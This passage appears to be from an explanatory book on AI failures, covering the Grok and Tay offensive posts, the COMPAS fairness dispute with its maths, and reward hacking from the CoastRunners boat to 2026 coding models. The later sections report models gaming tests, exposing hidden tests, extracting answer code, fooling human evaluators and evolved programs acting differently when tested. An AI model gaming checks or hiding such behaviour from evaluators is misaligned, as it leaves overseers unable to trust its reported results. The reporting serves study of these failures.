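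That is roughly what xAI says happened. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company updated some code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes xAI as saying that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" and made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

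This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it conveniently blames the instructions rather than the model, the expensive part of the product. But instructions can only bring out what a model is able to write. Musk's explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", is closer to Microsoft's complaint about manipulation. The two explanations are compatible, since instructions that made Grok follow other people's posts too closely would also have made it easier to manipulate.

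Text from strangers on the same social network shaped what both Tay and Grok posted, and their offensive replies appeared in public before anyone stopped them. Old code may be another common factor, though for Tay this rests on Thomas's guess about ALICE. The biggest difference is that a user had to supply the words Tay echoed, whereas xAI's own update changed Grok's behaviour for everybody at once. Laptop Mag's *Think Grok is bad?* presents Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, as a protection that Tay lacked, but a system prompt protects only as well as the instructions in it. In May 2025 Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

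### Checking tweets before they appear

Microsoft could have prevented most of the damage by removing the repeat function, but Tay would still have denied the Holocaust. A check on every tweet just before it was posted, whichever part of the program had produced it, would have covered both problems. Tay's refusal to make an antisemitic remark in ordinary conversation suggests that Microsoft already had part of such a check but had put it in the wrong place. After Grok's posts, xAI said it had taken action to ban hate speech "before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

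A list of banned words would have missed replies such as "It was made up," which is offensive only as an answer to a particular question. People would have had to read Tay's tweets alongside the messages they answered, at least for the first day. Miller and colleagues consider human monitoring for the first 24 hours the professional minimum, and argue that attackers would have thought Tay was immune if they had never seen their efforts succeed. If Tay sent 100 tweets a minute and each took five seconds to read, Microsoft would have needed about nine people reading at any one time.

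## The COMPAS reoffending score, 2016

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime, was biased against Black people. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested within two years, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant a similar chance of rearrest in both groups. Both claims were roughly right. When police rearrest one group more often than another, no realistic score can meet both standards. Nobody seems to have chosen between them before the county began using COMPAS.

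### How courts used the score

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. It dates from 1998 and had assessed more than a million offenders by early 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Courts in parts of the United States used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Broward County mainly used it to help decide whether to release defendants or jail them before trial.

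Most people booked into Broward's jail answered a questionnaire, and the software turned the answers into separate scores for the risk of reoffending, of violence and of failing to appear in court. Each score ran from 1 to 10. Northpointe labelled 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Each score ranked a defendant against other people, so an 8 didn't mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. According to Northpointe's user guide, the reoffending score predicted a new offence within two years.

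*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the story that started the dispute, reported that COMPAS had 137 questions, none of them about race, and that Northpointe did not disclose how it calculated the scores. The company, by then called Equivant, later said that most of the questions described a person's needs and were not used to calculate the risk score.

### ProPublica's count

ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward had assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters kept the people assessed before trial, searched public records for new arrests up to April 2016, and ended up with 7,214 people for the main comparison. They ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest because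 Northpointe's guide said such scores attracted more interest from the agencies that supervise offenders.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Medium or high score, among people with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low score, among people with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
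| New arrest, among people with a medium or high score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The third row gives the false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend. The fourth gives the false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom it failed to flag. These rates show that COMPAS tended to overestimate the risk from Black defendants and underestimate the risk from white ones.

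Some critics thought that only scores of 8 or more should count as a prediction of rearrest. ProPublica also tested this threshold, and the false positive rates fell to 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. The gap between the rates shrank in percentage points, but the ratio between them grew from about two to about three.

Differences in age and criminal record explain part of the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, looked only at people with no new arrest and found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. The remaining gap may reflect average differences between the groups in questionnaire answers that the adjustment left out, so it doesn't show that Northpointe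 built race into the formula.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's researchers instead measured the share of people with a medium or high score who were later arrested again (the last row of the table). This share, the positive predictive value, was 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants. Chouldechova calls equality on this measure "predictive parity". Three other researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, defended COMPAS with a closely related standard, calibration, which requires each score from 1 to 10 to carry the same chance of rearrest in both groups. COMPAS roughly met that standard too.

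Calibration is desirable because if a 7 meant a 60 per cent risk for one group and 40 per cent for the other, a judge who knew this would have an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently based on their race.

However, when men and women were compared, Broward's use of COMPAS failed the kind of test that Northpointe used to defend the score on race. ProPublica found that 61.2 per cent of men with a high score had a new arrest within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women. A Broward judge who read "high risk" in a woman's file would therefore have overestimated the danger. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward did not use it.

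### Why both could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' measures are tied together by a short equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the whole group with a new arrest.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of *N* defendants, *pN* have a new arrest. The score flags all of these except the share it misses, so it correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR)*N* people. The other (1 − *p*)*N* defendants have no new arrest, and the score wrongly flags (1 − *p*) × FPR × *N* of them. PPV is the correct share of all flags, so the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones must be (1 − PPV)/PPV. This gives

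(1 − *p*) × FPR / [*p*(1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and multiplying both sides by *p*(1 − FNR)/(1 − *p*) produces Chouldechova's version. ProPublica's counts fit it, as they must:

| | *p*/(1 − *p*) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| White defendants | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

To isolate the effect of the base rate, suppose a score had the same PPV (60 per cent) and the same false negative rate (35 per cent) for both groups. With a base rate of 51 per cent, the false positive rate is 1.04 × 0.67 × 0.65, or about 45 per cent. With a base rate of 39 per cent, it is 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.65, or about 28 per cent. A large part of the gap ProPublica found would therefore appear in any score with these properties.

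The designers could instead equalise the errors, with a false positive rate of 32 per cent and a false negative rate of 37 per cent for both groups. A medium or high score would then mean a 67 per cent chance of rearrest for a Black defendant and a 56 per cent chance for a white one, which would not meet Northpointe's standard.

Chouldechova also calculated that if the PPV stayed at 59 per cent for both groups, giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as white ones would mean missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, up from 28 per cent. Chouldechova suggests that, at least in some cases, it may be better to let the PPV differ a little between groups, since even a small difference allows much more equal error rates. One way is to set a different cutoff for each group, but then two people with the same score could receive different labels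 because of their race.

### The general theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores that are probabilities, without any cutoff. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30 per cent have the property in question.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the property have the same average score in both groups.
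- Balance for the positive class: people with the property have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have the same base rate.

A few lines of algebra show why. Let *x* be the average score of people who are later arrested again and *y* the average score of everyone else. Suppose both averages are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. Rearranging gives (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*). If *x* is less than 1, then *y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, and the base rates are equal. If *x* is 1, then *y* is 0, and the score has predicted every case correctly.

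Neither exception is much help to a court. Nobody can predict crime perfectly, and Broward's base rates differed by 12 percentage points. Even with equal base rates, the easiest way to meet all three conditions is to give everyone the same score, which doesn't help a judge distinguish between defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if one of the exceptions nearly holds.

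The theorem covers any way of assigning risk, including a judge's own estimates, so a court that dropped COMPAS would still face the conflict. It would be harder to see, because judges don't usually write down a probability for each defendant.

### A mistake in ProPublica's data

The base rates of 51 and 39 per cent are probably too high. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so anyone scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. The reporters kept only the people in this group who had been rearrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) applies the same cutoff date to everyone, which lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

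The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate is calculated only from people without a new arrest and the false negative rate only from people with one, so including too many people who were rearrested makes little difference to either. The positive predictive value, the share of people with a medium or high score who were rearrested, depends on both groups, so the correction lowers it. If the mistake affected both races in the same proportion, the true rearrest rates were nearer 42 per cent for Black defendants and 31 per cent for white ones, and a medium or high score meant about a 54 per cent chance of rearrest for Black defendants and 50 per cent for white ones.

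ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, and so does the mathematical explanation for it, because the base rates still differ. But COMPAS looks less useful on the corrected figures, since roughly half of the people it flagged had no new arrest. ProPublica also matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 cases found mistakes in 3.75 per cent of them, too few to explain a gap of 21 percentage points.

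### Rearrest as a proxy for crime

Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data record only who was arrested again. ProPublica and Northpointe both used rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. Chouldechova points out that this proxy misses many crimes. According to FBI figures for 2015, police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, usually by arresting someone.

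Crimes missing from arrest records matter more for a comparison of two groups when police catch offenders in one group at a higher rate. Suppose half the people in each group reoffend, and police arrest 80 per cent of the reoffenders in group A but only 60 per cent in group B, perhaps because they patrol A's neighbourhoods more. The rearrest rates are then 40 and 30 per cent. A score that gave everyone in A a risk of 40 per cent and everyone in B 30 per cent would be perfectly calibrated to rearrest. A county that detained everyone above 35 per cent would then jail all of A and none of B, although the two groups were equally likely to reoffend.

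This weakens Northpointe's defence, which shows only that a given score meant a similar chance of arrest for Black and white defendants. It also makes ProPublica's figures less certain, because some people ProPublica counted as false positives may have committed crimes that police never solved. Nobody knows how large either effect was in Broward. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, quotes a figure that police arrest Black people for drug offences at almost four times the rate of white people. Without a measure of how often each group commits drug offences, nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from policing and how much from behaviour.

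The score can also affect the records that people later use to evaluate it. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a high score, the defendant has fewer chances to commit a crime. The records can then understate the defendant's risk, much as intensive care made asthma look safe in the Pittsburgh pneumonia records.

Some researchers use convictions instead of arrests. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* does so to reduce the social biases in arrest data. This excludes arrests that don't lead to a conviction, but a conviction normally begins with an arrest, so the data still omit crimes that police missed.

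### Untrained people and a two-fact model

People arguing about the fairness of COMPAS took for granted that it predicted reoffending reasonably well. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested this assumption by comparing COMPAS with people who had no particular training. They took 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's data and paid 400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs, to predict who would reoffend within two years. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of a defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, and learned after each guess whether it was right.

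*Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) reports that individual participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 38 to 80 per cent. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority vote was right 67 per cent of the time. Telling a second set of participants the defendant's race made almost no difference. IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime* gives COMPAS's accuracy as 65.2 per cent. Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism* reports that Dressel and Farid also built a simple formula, using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, that was right 67 per cent of the time. Since 48 per cent of the 1,000 defendants had a new arrest, predicting no new arrest every time would have been right 52 per cent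 of the time.

COMPAS's developer, Equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs and had not checked their results on an independent set of defendants. The correction about the inputs makes the comparison less dramatic, but it doesn't explain why two facts about a defendant were enough to match the accuracy of a commercial product.

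Holsinger and colleagues, who include several officials of the federal courts' administrative office, thought the experiment gave the untrained people unfair help because the descriptions contained almost nothing except good predictors of crime. A real judge also has to deal with victims' statements, family circumstances and much else that may be irrelevant or misleading. The participants could also learn from their mistakes, while judges rarely hear what became of the people they release. Holsinger and colleagues added that COMPAS beat the average individual by a small but statistically significant margin. Several of them had spent much of their careers on risk assessment, though they say none had ties to Northpointe. Dressel and Farid disagreed that the feedback made the test unrealistic. They told Scientific American that people who make these predictions in real life have experience of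 criminal justice that the online participants lacked.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reported new experiments on this question. On the same kind of task, the result was nearly the same as before, with people right 64 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. Without feedback, people's accuracy fell only to 62 per cent. But people did much worse when they had to predict violent crime, for which only 11 per cent of defendants had a new arrest. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time and people with feedback 83 per cent. People without feedback were right only 60 per cent of the time, because they expected far too much violence. Predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would have been about as accurate as COMPAS.

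A better test is how well people and programs rank defendants by risk. Lin and colleagues ran this test with data from another risk tool, the LSI-R, and gave participants ten extra facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. In one set of cases, the half of offenders whom participants ranked as riskiest included 58 per cent of those who returned to prison, hardly better than picking at random. The half that the LSI-R ranked as riskiest included 74 per cent.

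Bansak found another weakness in Dressel and Farid's crowd by treating the share of the 20 people who predicted a new crime as the probability that the defendant would commit one. These estimates were too extreme, which made them less reliable than the probabilities from two statistical models. This matters to a judge who has to weigh a moderate risk against the harm of detention.

These studies are good evidence for statistical prediction in general, but weaker evidence for COMPAS. Bansak tested models built for the purpose, and Lin and colleagues' own simple model scored 68 per cent on the Broward defendants, 3 percentage points more than COMPAS. None of the experiments compared COMPAS with judges deciding real cases, so they can't show whether COMPAS improved decisions in Broward.

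American courts can exclude expert testimony that doesn't help a judge or jury, and some commentators cite Dressel and Farid's comparison with untrained people to argue that risk scores don't help. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* defends the scores on the ground that people naturally expect anyone who has recently committed a violent act to commit another, although most don't. Lin and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake about violent crime.

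### What kind of failure it was

Yampolskiy's list describes COMPAS as a reoffending score with a racial bias. Under the rule about first occurrences, the list should include the LSI-R instead. ProPublica cites a 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme, in which the LSI-R wrongly classed 42.7 per cent of the African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 per cent of the white men.

COMPAS was only a mild failure of accuracy, because courts got roughly the mediocre performance that its developer, Northpointe, had published. ProPublica found that COMPAS correctly ranked two defendants by risk 63.6 per cent of the time using the three bands, or 66.4 per cent using the full scale of 1 to 10. Northpointe's own study had reported 68 per cent, and the company cited 70 per cent as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy. ProPublica's most alarming figure was that only 20 per cent of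 the people flagged for violence had a new arrest for a violent crime. That partly reflects how rare such arrests were, since about 8 per cent of people with a low violence score had one.

Whether the score was unfair depends on how a court uses it. Chouldechova gives a formula for the case in which a high score brings a longer sentence. Among people who are not rearrested, the average extra penalty for Black defendants is the difference between the longest and shortest sentence, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a medium or high score added six months, Black defendants who were not rearrested would serve an average of 1.3 months more than white defendants who were not rearrested. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, such as drug treatment or job training. A false positive may then be a benefit, and people whose risk the score underestimates lose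 out.

Broward used the score to help decide who stayed in jail before trial. For that use, the false positive rate seems the more important measure, because false positives are people who might be kept in jail with no gain in safety. COMPAS counts as an AI failure under the wide definition because it was deployed to support fair decisions about detention and fell short on that measure. ProPublica did not count how many people judges detained because of their scores, so the size of the harm is unknown.

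There was also a failure of disclosure, though publishing the formula would not have fixed it, because calculating a false positive rate requires scores matched to later arrests. ProPublica could obtain these only because Florida has strong open-records laws. A 2013 review of 19 American risk tools found that most had been evaluated in only one or two studies, often conducted by the tools' developers. One of the reviewers, Sarah Desmarais, told ProPublica that data on racial bias did "not exist". The US attorney general, Eric Holder, had asked the federal sentencing commission to study the question, but the commission was not doing so when ProPublica published its analysis.

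### Choosing a standard in advance

Broward County could have prevented much of the problem by calculating the score's error rates for each race before judges relied on it, deciding openly which errors mattered most in pretrial detention, and setting the cutoff to match. The calculation was possible. Researchers at Florida State University had already linked Broward's scores to later criminal records in 2010, and the table ProPublica used needs only four counts for each group.

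ProPublica's figures show that if judges had treated only scores of 8 or more as a warning, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 16 per cent instead of 45. But more people who were later arrested again would have been labelled low-risk, and Chouldechova cites estimates that each such error costs between 2.6 and 15 times as much as a false positive. A county that accepted those estimates might reasonably have kept the lower cutoff, but it would have had to justify that choice to the people it held in jail.

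## The boat-racing agent that never finished the race, 2016

In December 2016, the AI company OpenAI described an agent (a program that chooses actions) that it had trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. OpenAI had used the game's score as a proxy for racing well. The agent drove in circles and hit the same three targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, which earned it more points than human players got. This behavior is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. Researchers had seen reward hacking in the 1990s, and testers still find it in the most capable models of 2026.

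### Learning from reward

OpenAI trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions pay best. At each step the program is in some state, such as the boat's position and speed, and takes an action, such as steering left. The action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and earns a reward, which is just a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

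*R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

Here *R*₁ is the reward for the first step, *R*₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, ten points are worth 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 the step after that.

### The lagoon

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explained that the company had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so it included the game in an internal set of benchmark tests for programs that learn to play racing games.

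The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared after being hit. It turned in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. While circling, it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

The benchmark could have misled anyone who saw only the agent's scores, which were 20 per cent higher than human players' scores, into concluding that it was an excellent racer. The difference also doesn't mean that the agent was better than people at collecting points, because people who are trying to win a race have a reason to leave targets behind. OpenAI didn't report how many people had played or what they were aiming for.

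The AI Incident Database lists the experiment as Incident 65 and gives its timing as "post-deployment", although OpenAI had deployed nothing.

### How big a prize for finishing would have to be

OpenAI did not publish the points or the discount factor, so the figures here are invented. In this example, one step lasts as long as one lap of the lagoon, each target is worth 10 points, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A boat in the lagoon hits three targets per step indefinitely, while a boat on the course hits two per step and finishes after ten steps, which ends the game.

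| Policy | Points per step | Steps | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 30 | No limit | 30/(1 − 0.9) = 300 |
| Race | 20 | 10 | 20 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9) = 130.3 |

Looping is the better policy by a wide margin, so further training would only make the agent loop more reliably.

If the game adds a bonus of *B* points for finishing on the tenth step, discounting reduces its value to 0.9⁹ × *B*, or 0.3874*B*. Racing becomes the better policy when 130.3 + 0.3874*B* is more than 300, so the bonus must exceed about 438 points, over twice the combined value of all the targets on the course. If γ is 0.99, the bonus must exceed about 3,075 points, because a higher γ gives more weight to future rewards and the supply of targets is endless.

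A time limit doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the game stops after 30 steps and the agent doesn't discount at all. Looping throughout earns 900 points, and racing at once earns 200 + *B*. But looping for 20 steps and then racing earns 800 + *B*, which is always more than racing at once. With any bonus above 100 points, the agent would finish the race, but as late as possible.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

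Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say it circled the target.) Under the rule about first occurrences, the bicycle belongs on Yampolskiy's list more than the boat does.

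Researchers add rewards like these, called shaping rewards, because an agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may take a very long time to reach it by chance. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives a small example. A bicycle loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If it also gains 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, earning 1 point every two steps. If a step back loses an extra 3 points, each such pair of steps loses 2 points and the goal is again worth reaching.

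Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe in general. Give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. For every move from a state *s* to a state *s*′, add the reward

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Over a route through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ, the discounted sum of these additions is

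[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) shrinks towards zero as the route gets longer. That leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, so the additions change every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. (When γ is 1, the proof also needs an end state with a potential of zero.) Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal, which is useful because training often stops short of the best one.

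Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the problem, any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, can make a worse policy score highest.

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) explains the boat race with this theorem, treating the targets as shaping rewards that were not based on a potential. This accounts for the looping because, without discounting, potential-based rewards add up to zero on any trip that returns to the same state, whereas the boat in the invented example gained 30 points on each lap of the lagoon. But the theorem only preserves the best policy under the original reward, and OpenAI doesn't describe any original reward for finishing. The targets seem to have been the whole objective, not an addition to a good one, so someone would have had to reward finishing before the theorem could help.

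### Similar loopholes in other experiments

Two collections of such cases appeared in 2018. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, merged several existing lists into one with 30 examples and invited people to submit more. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains first-hand accounts from researchers who breed programs or simulated creatures. A computer scores each candidate with a fitness function, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats this many times. The fitness function has the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning.

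The first two experiments in the table come from Lehman and colleagues and the third from Krakovna's list.

| Experiment | Intended behaviour | What earned a high score | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual creatures | Walking or crawling | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures fell over |
| Automatic program repair | Fixing a faulty sorting program | Output with no numbers out of order | The program always returned an empty list |
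| Robot arm | Sliding a block across a table | The block at a target position | The arm moved the table |

Karl Sims, who bred the virtual creatures, fixed the problem by letting each one settle before he began measuring. Other loopholes were harder to close. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and at first he measured the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then measured the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. Some creatures then evolved into a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. Judging by their scores, jumping had improved almost tenfold, and Krcah learned otherwise only by watching them.

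These collections show that reward hacking happens with many methods and measures, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, none of which described experiments that went as planned, and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. If the 90 submissions came from 1,000 experiments, the rate of surprises would be 9 per cent, and if they came from 100,000, it would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent. The true rate could also be higher than any list suggests, because researchers usually fix such problems without publishing them. Lehman and colleagues believe that a badly chosen fitness function is probably the most common source of surprise in their field, but this doesn't tell us what share of experiments go wrong that way.

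*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) took a more systematic approach, which it said had been rare in research on when reward hacking occurs. It tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic control and blood-glucose monitoring. This kind of experiment can show how agents respond to a faulty reward, but not how often engineers write one by accident.

### Learning the reward from people

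OpenAI suggested three remedies in 2016. An agent could imitate human players, most of whom try to finish the course. It could receive feedback from people watching it. Or it could learn from many similar games what players usually aim for, though an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant even where it was dangerous.

In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes a way to train an agent using human feedback. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network predicts a reward for each moment of each clip, and the softmax formula converts the clips' total rewards into the probability that the person will pick each one. If the totals are 2 and 1, the first clip has a probability of about 73 per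 cent. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people made become more probable. Meanwhile the agent learns to earn as much of the predicted reward as it can. People keep comparing new clips throughout, so they can correct the network when the agent starts to exploit a mistake in it.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgements, which took a person less than an hour, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers had spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task and got a less elegant flip. They also trained an agent to keep level with the other cars in Enduro, a driving game that rewards overtaking. Results on other games were mixed, and in some the agents learned less well from human judgements than from the score.

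The new method also had a loophole. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved because they had trouble judging depth from the video. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. OpenAI acknowledged that the method is only as good as the evaluators' sense of what correct behaviour looks like. Their approval is still a proxy for the intended behaviour, although usually a much closer one than points in a game.

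In 2016 OpenAI thought that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. This is plausible because anyone can see that a burning boat going the wrong way is not racing well. But a clip of one or two seconds might show only a boat hitting a target at speed, so the evaluators would probably have needed longer clips or a map of the boat's route.

### Coding models in 2025 and 2026

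Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning to train language models to write software, and they often use automated tests to judge whether the software is good enough. Passing the tests is a proxy for working software. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking by OpenAI's o3.

Researchers have since begun to measure reward hacking on fixed sets of tasks, which lets them calculate how often it happens, as a list of anecdotes does not. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploits in 13.9 per cent of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Zero but none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. The result depends heavily on the tasks, though. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every model it tested tried to hack the reward on problems selected for their difficulty, even in an environment hardened against it. A loophole adds more to a model's expected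 reward when the model has little chance of solving the problem honestly, so a low rate on easier tasks may not carry over to harder ones.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, the largest of which was to build the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. The best agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure reward hacking. It may overstate the problem, because a programmer who isn't gaming the tests can also write features that work separately and fail together. Weaker models would probably make more of these honest mistakes.

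In June 2026 reward hacking disrupted one of the best-known measures of AI progress, METR's "50% time horizon". The measure is an estimate of how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one case the model put code in its trial submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

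The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model faces ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 20 per cent and its time horizon would be below 20 hours. If the testers discard the six attempts, its success rate is 50 per cent and its time horizon would be about 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, its success rate is 80 per cent and its time horizon would be above 20 hours.

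METR didn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, it thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also warned that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, though METR said the review didn't change its conclusions. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI's own documentation for the model also acknowledges some instances of cheating.

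The boat broke no rule of CoastRunners, where the targets reappeared by design. But some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating used strategies that the tasks disallowed, so explicitly forbidding a behavior is evidently not enough to prevent it.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had only learned to avoid detection. Something similar has happened in a far simpler system. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms soon evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs and to copy themselves quickly everywhere else. Making the test inputs resemble the normal ones helped only partly. Ofria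 solved the problem by tracking how fast the organisms copied themselves in their normal environment.

### A reward for finishing

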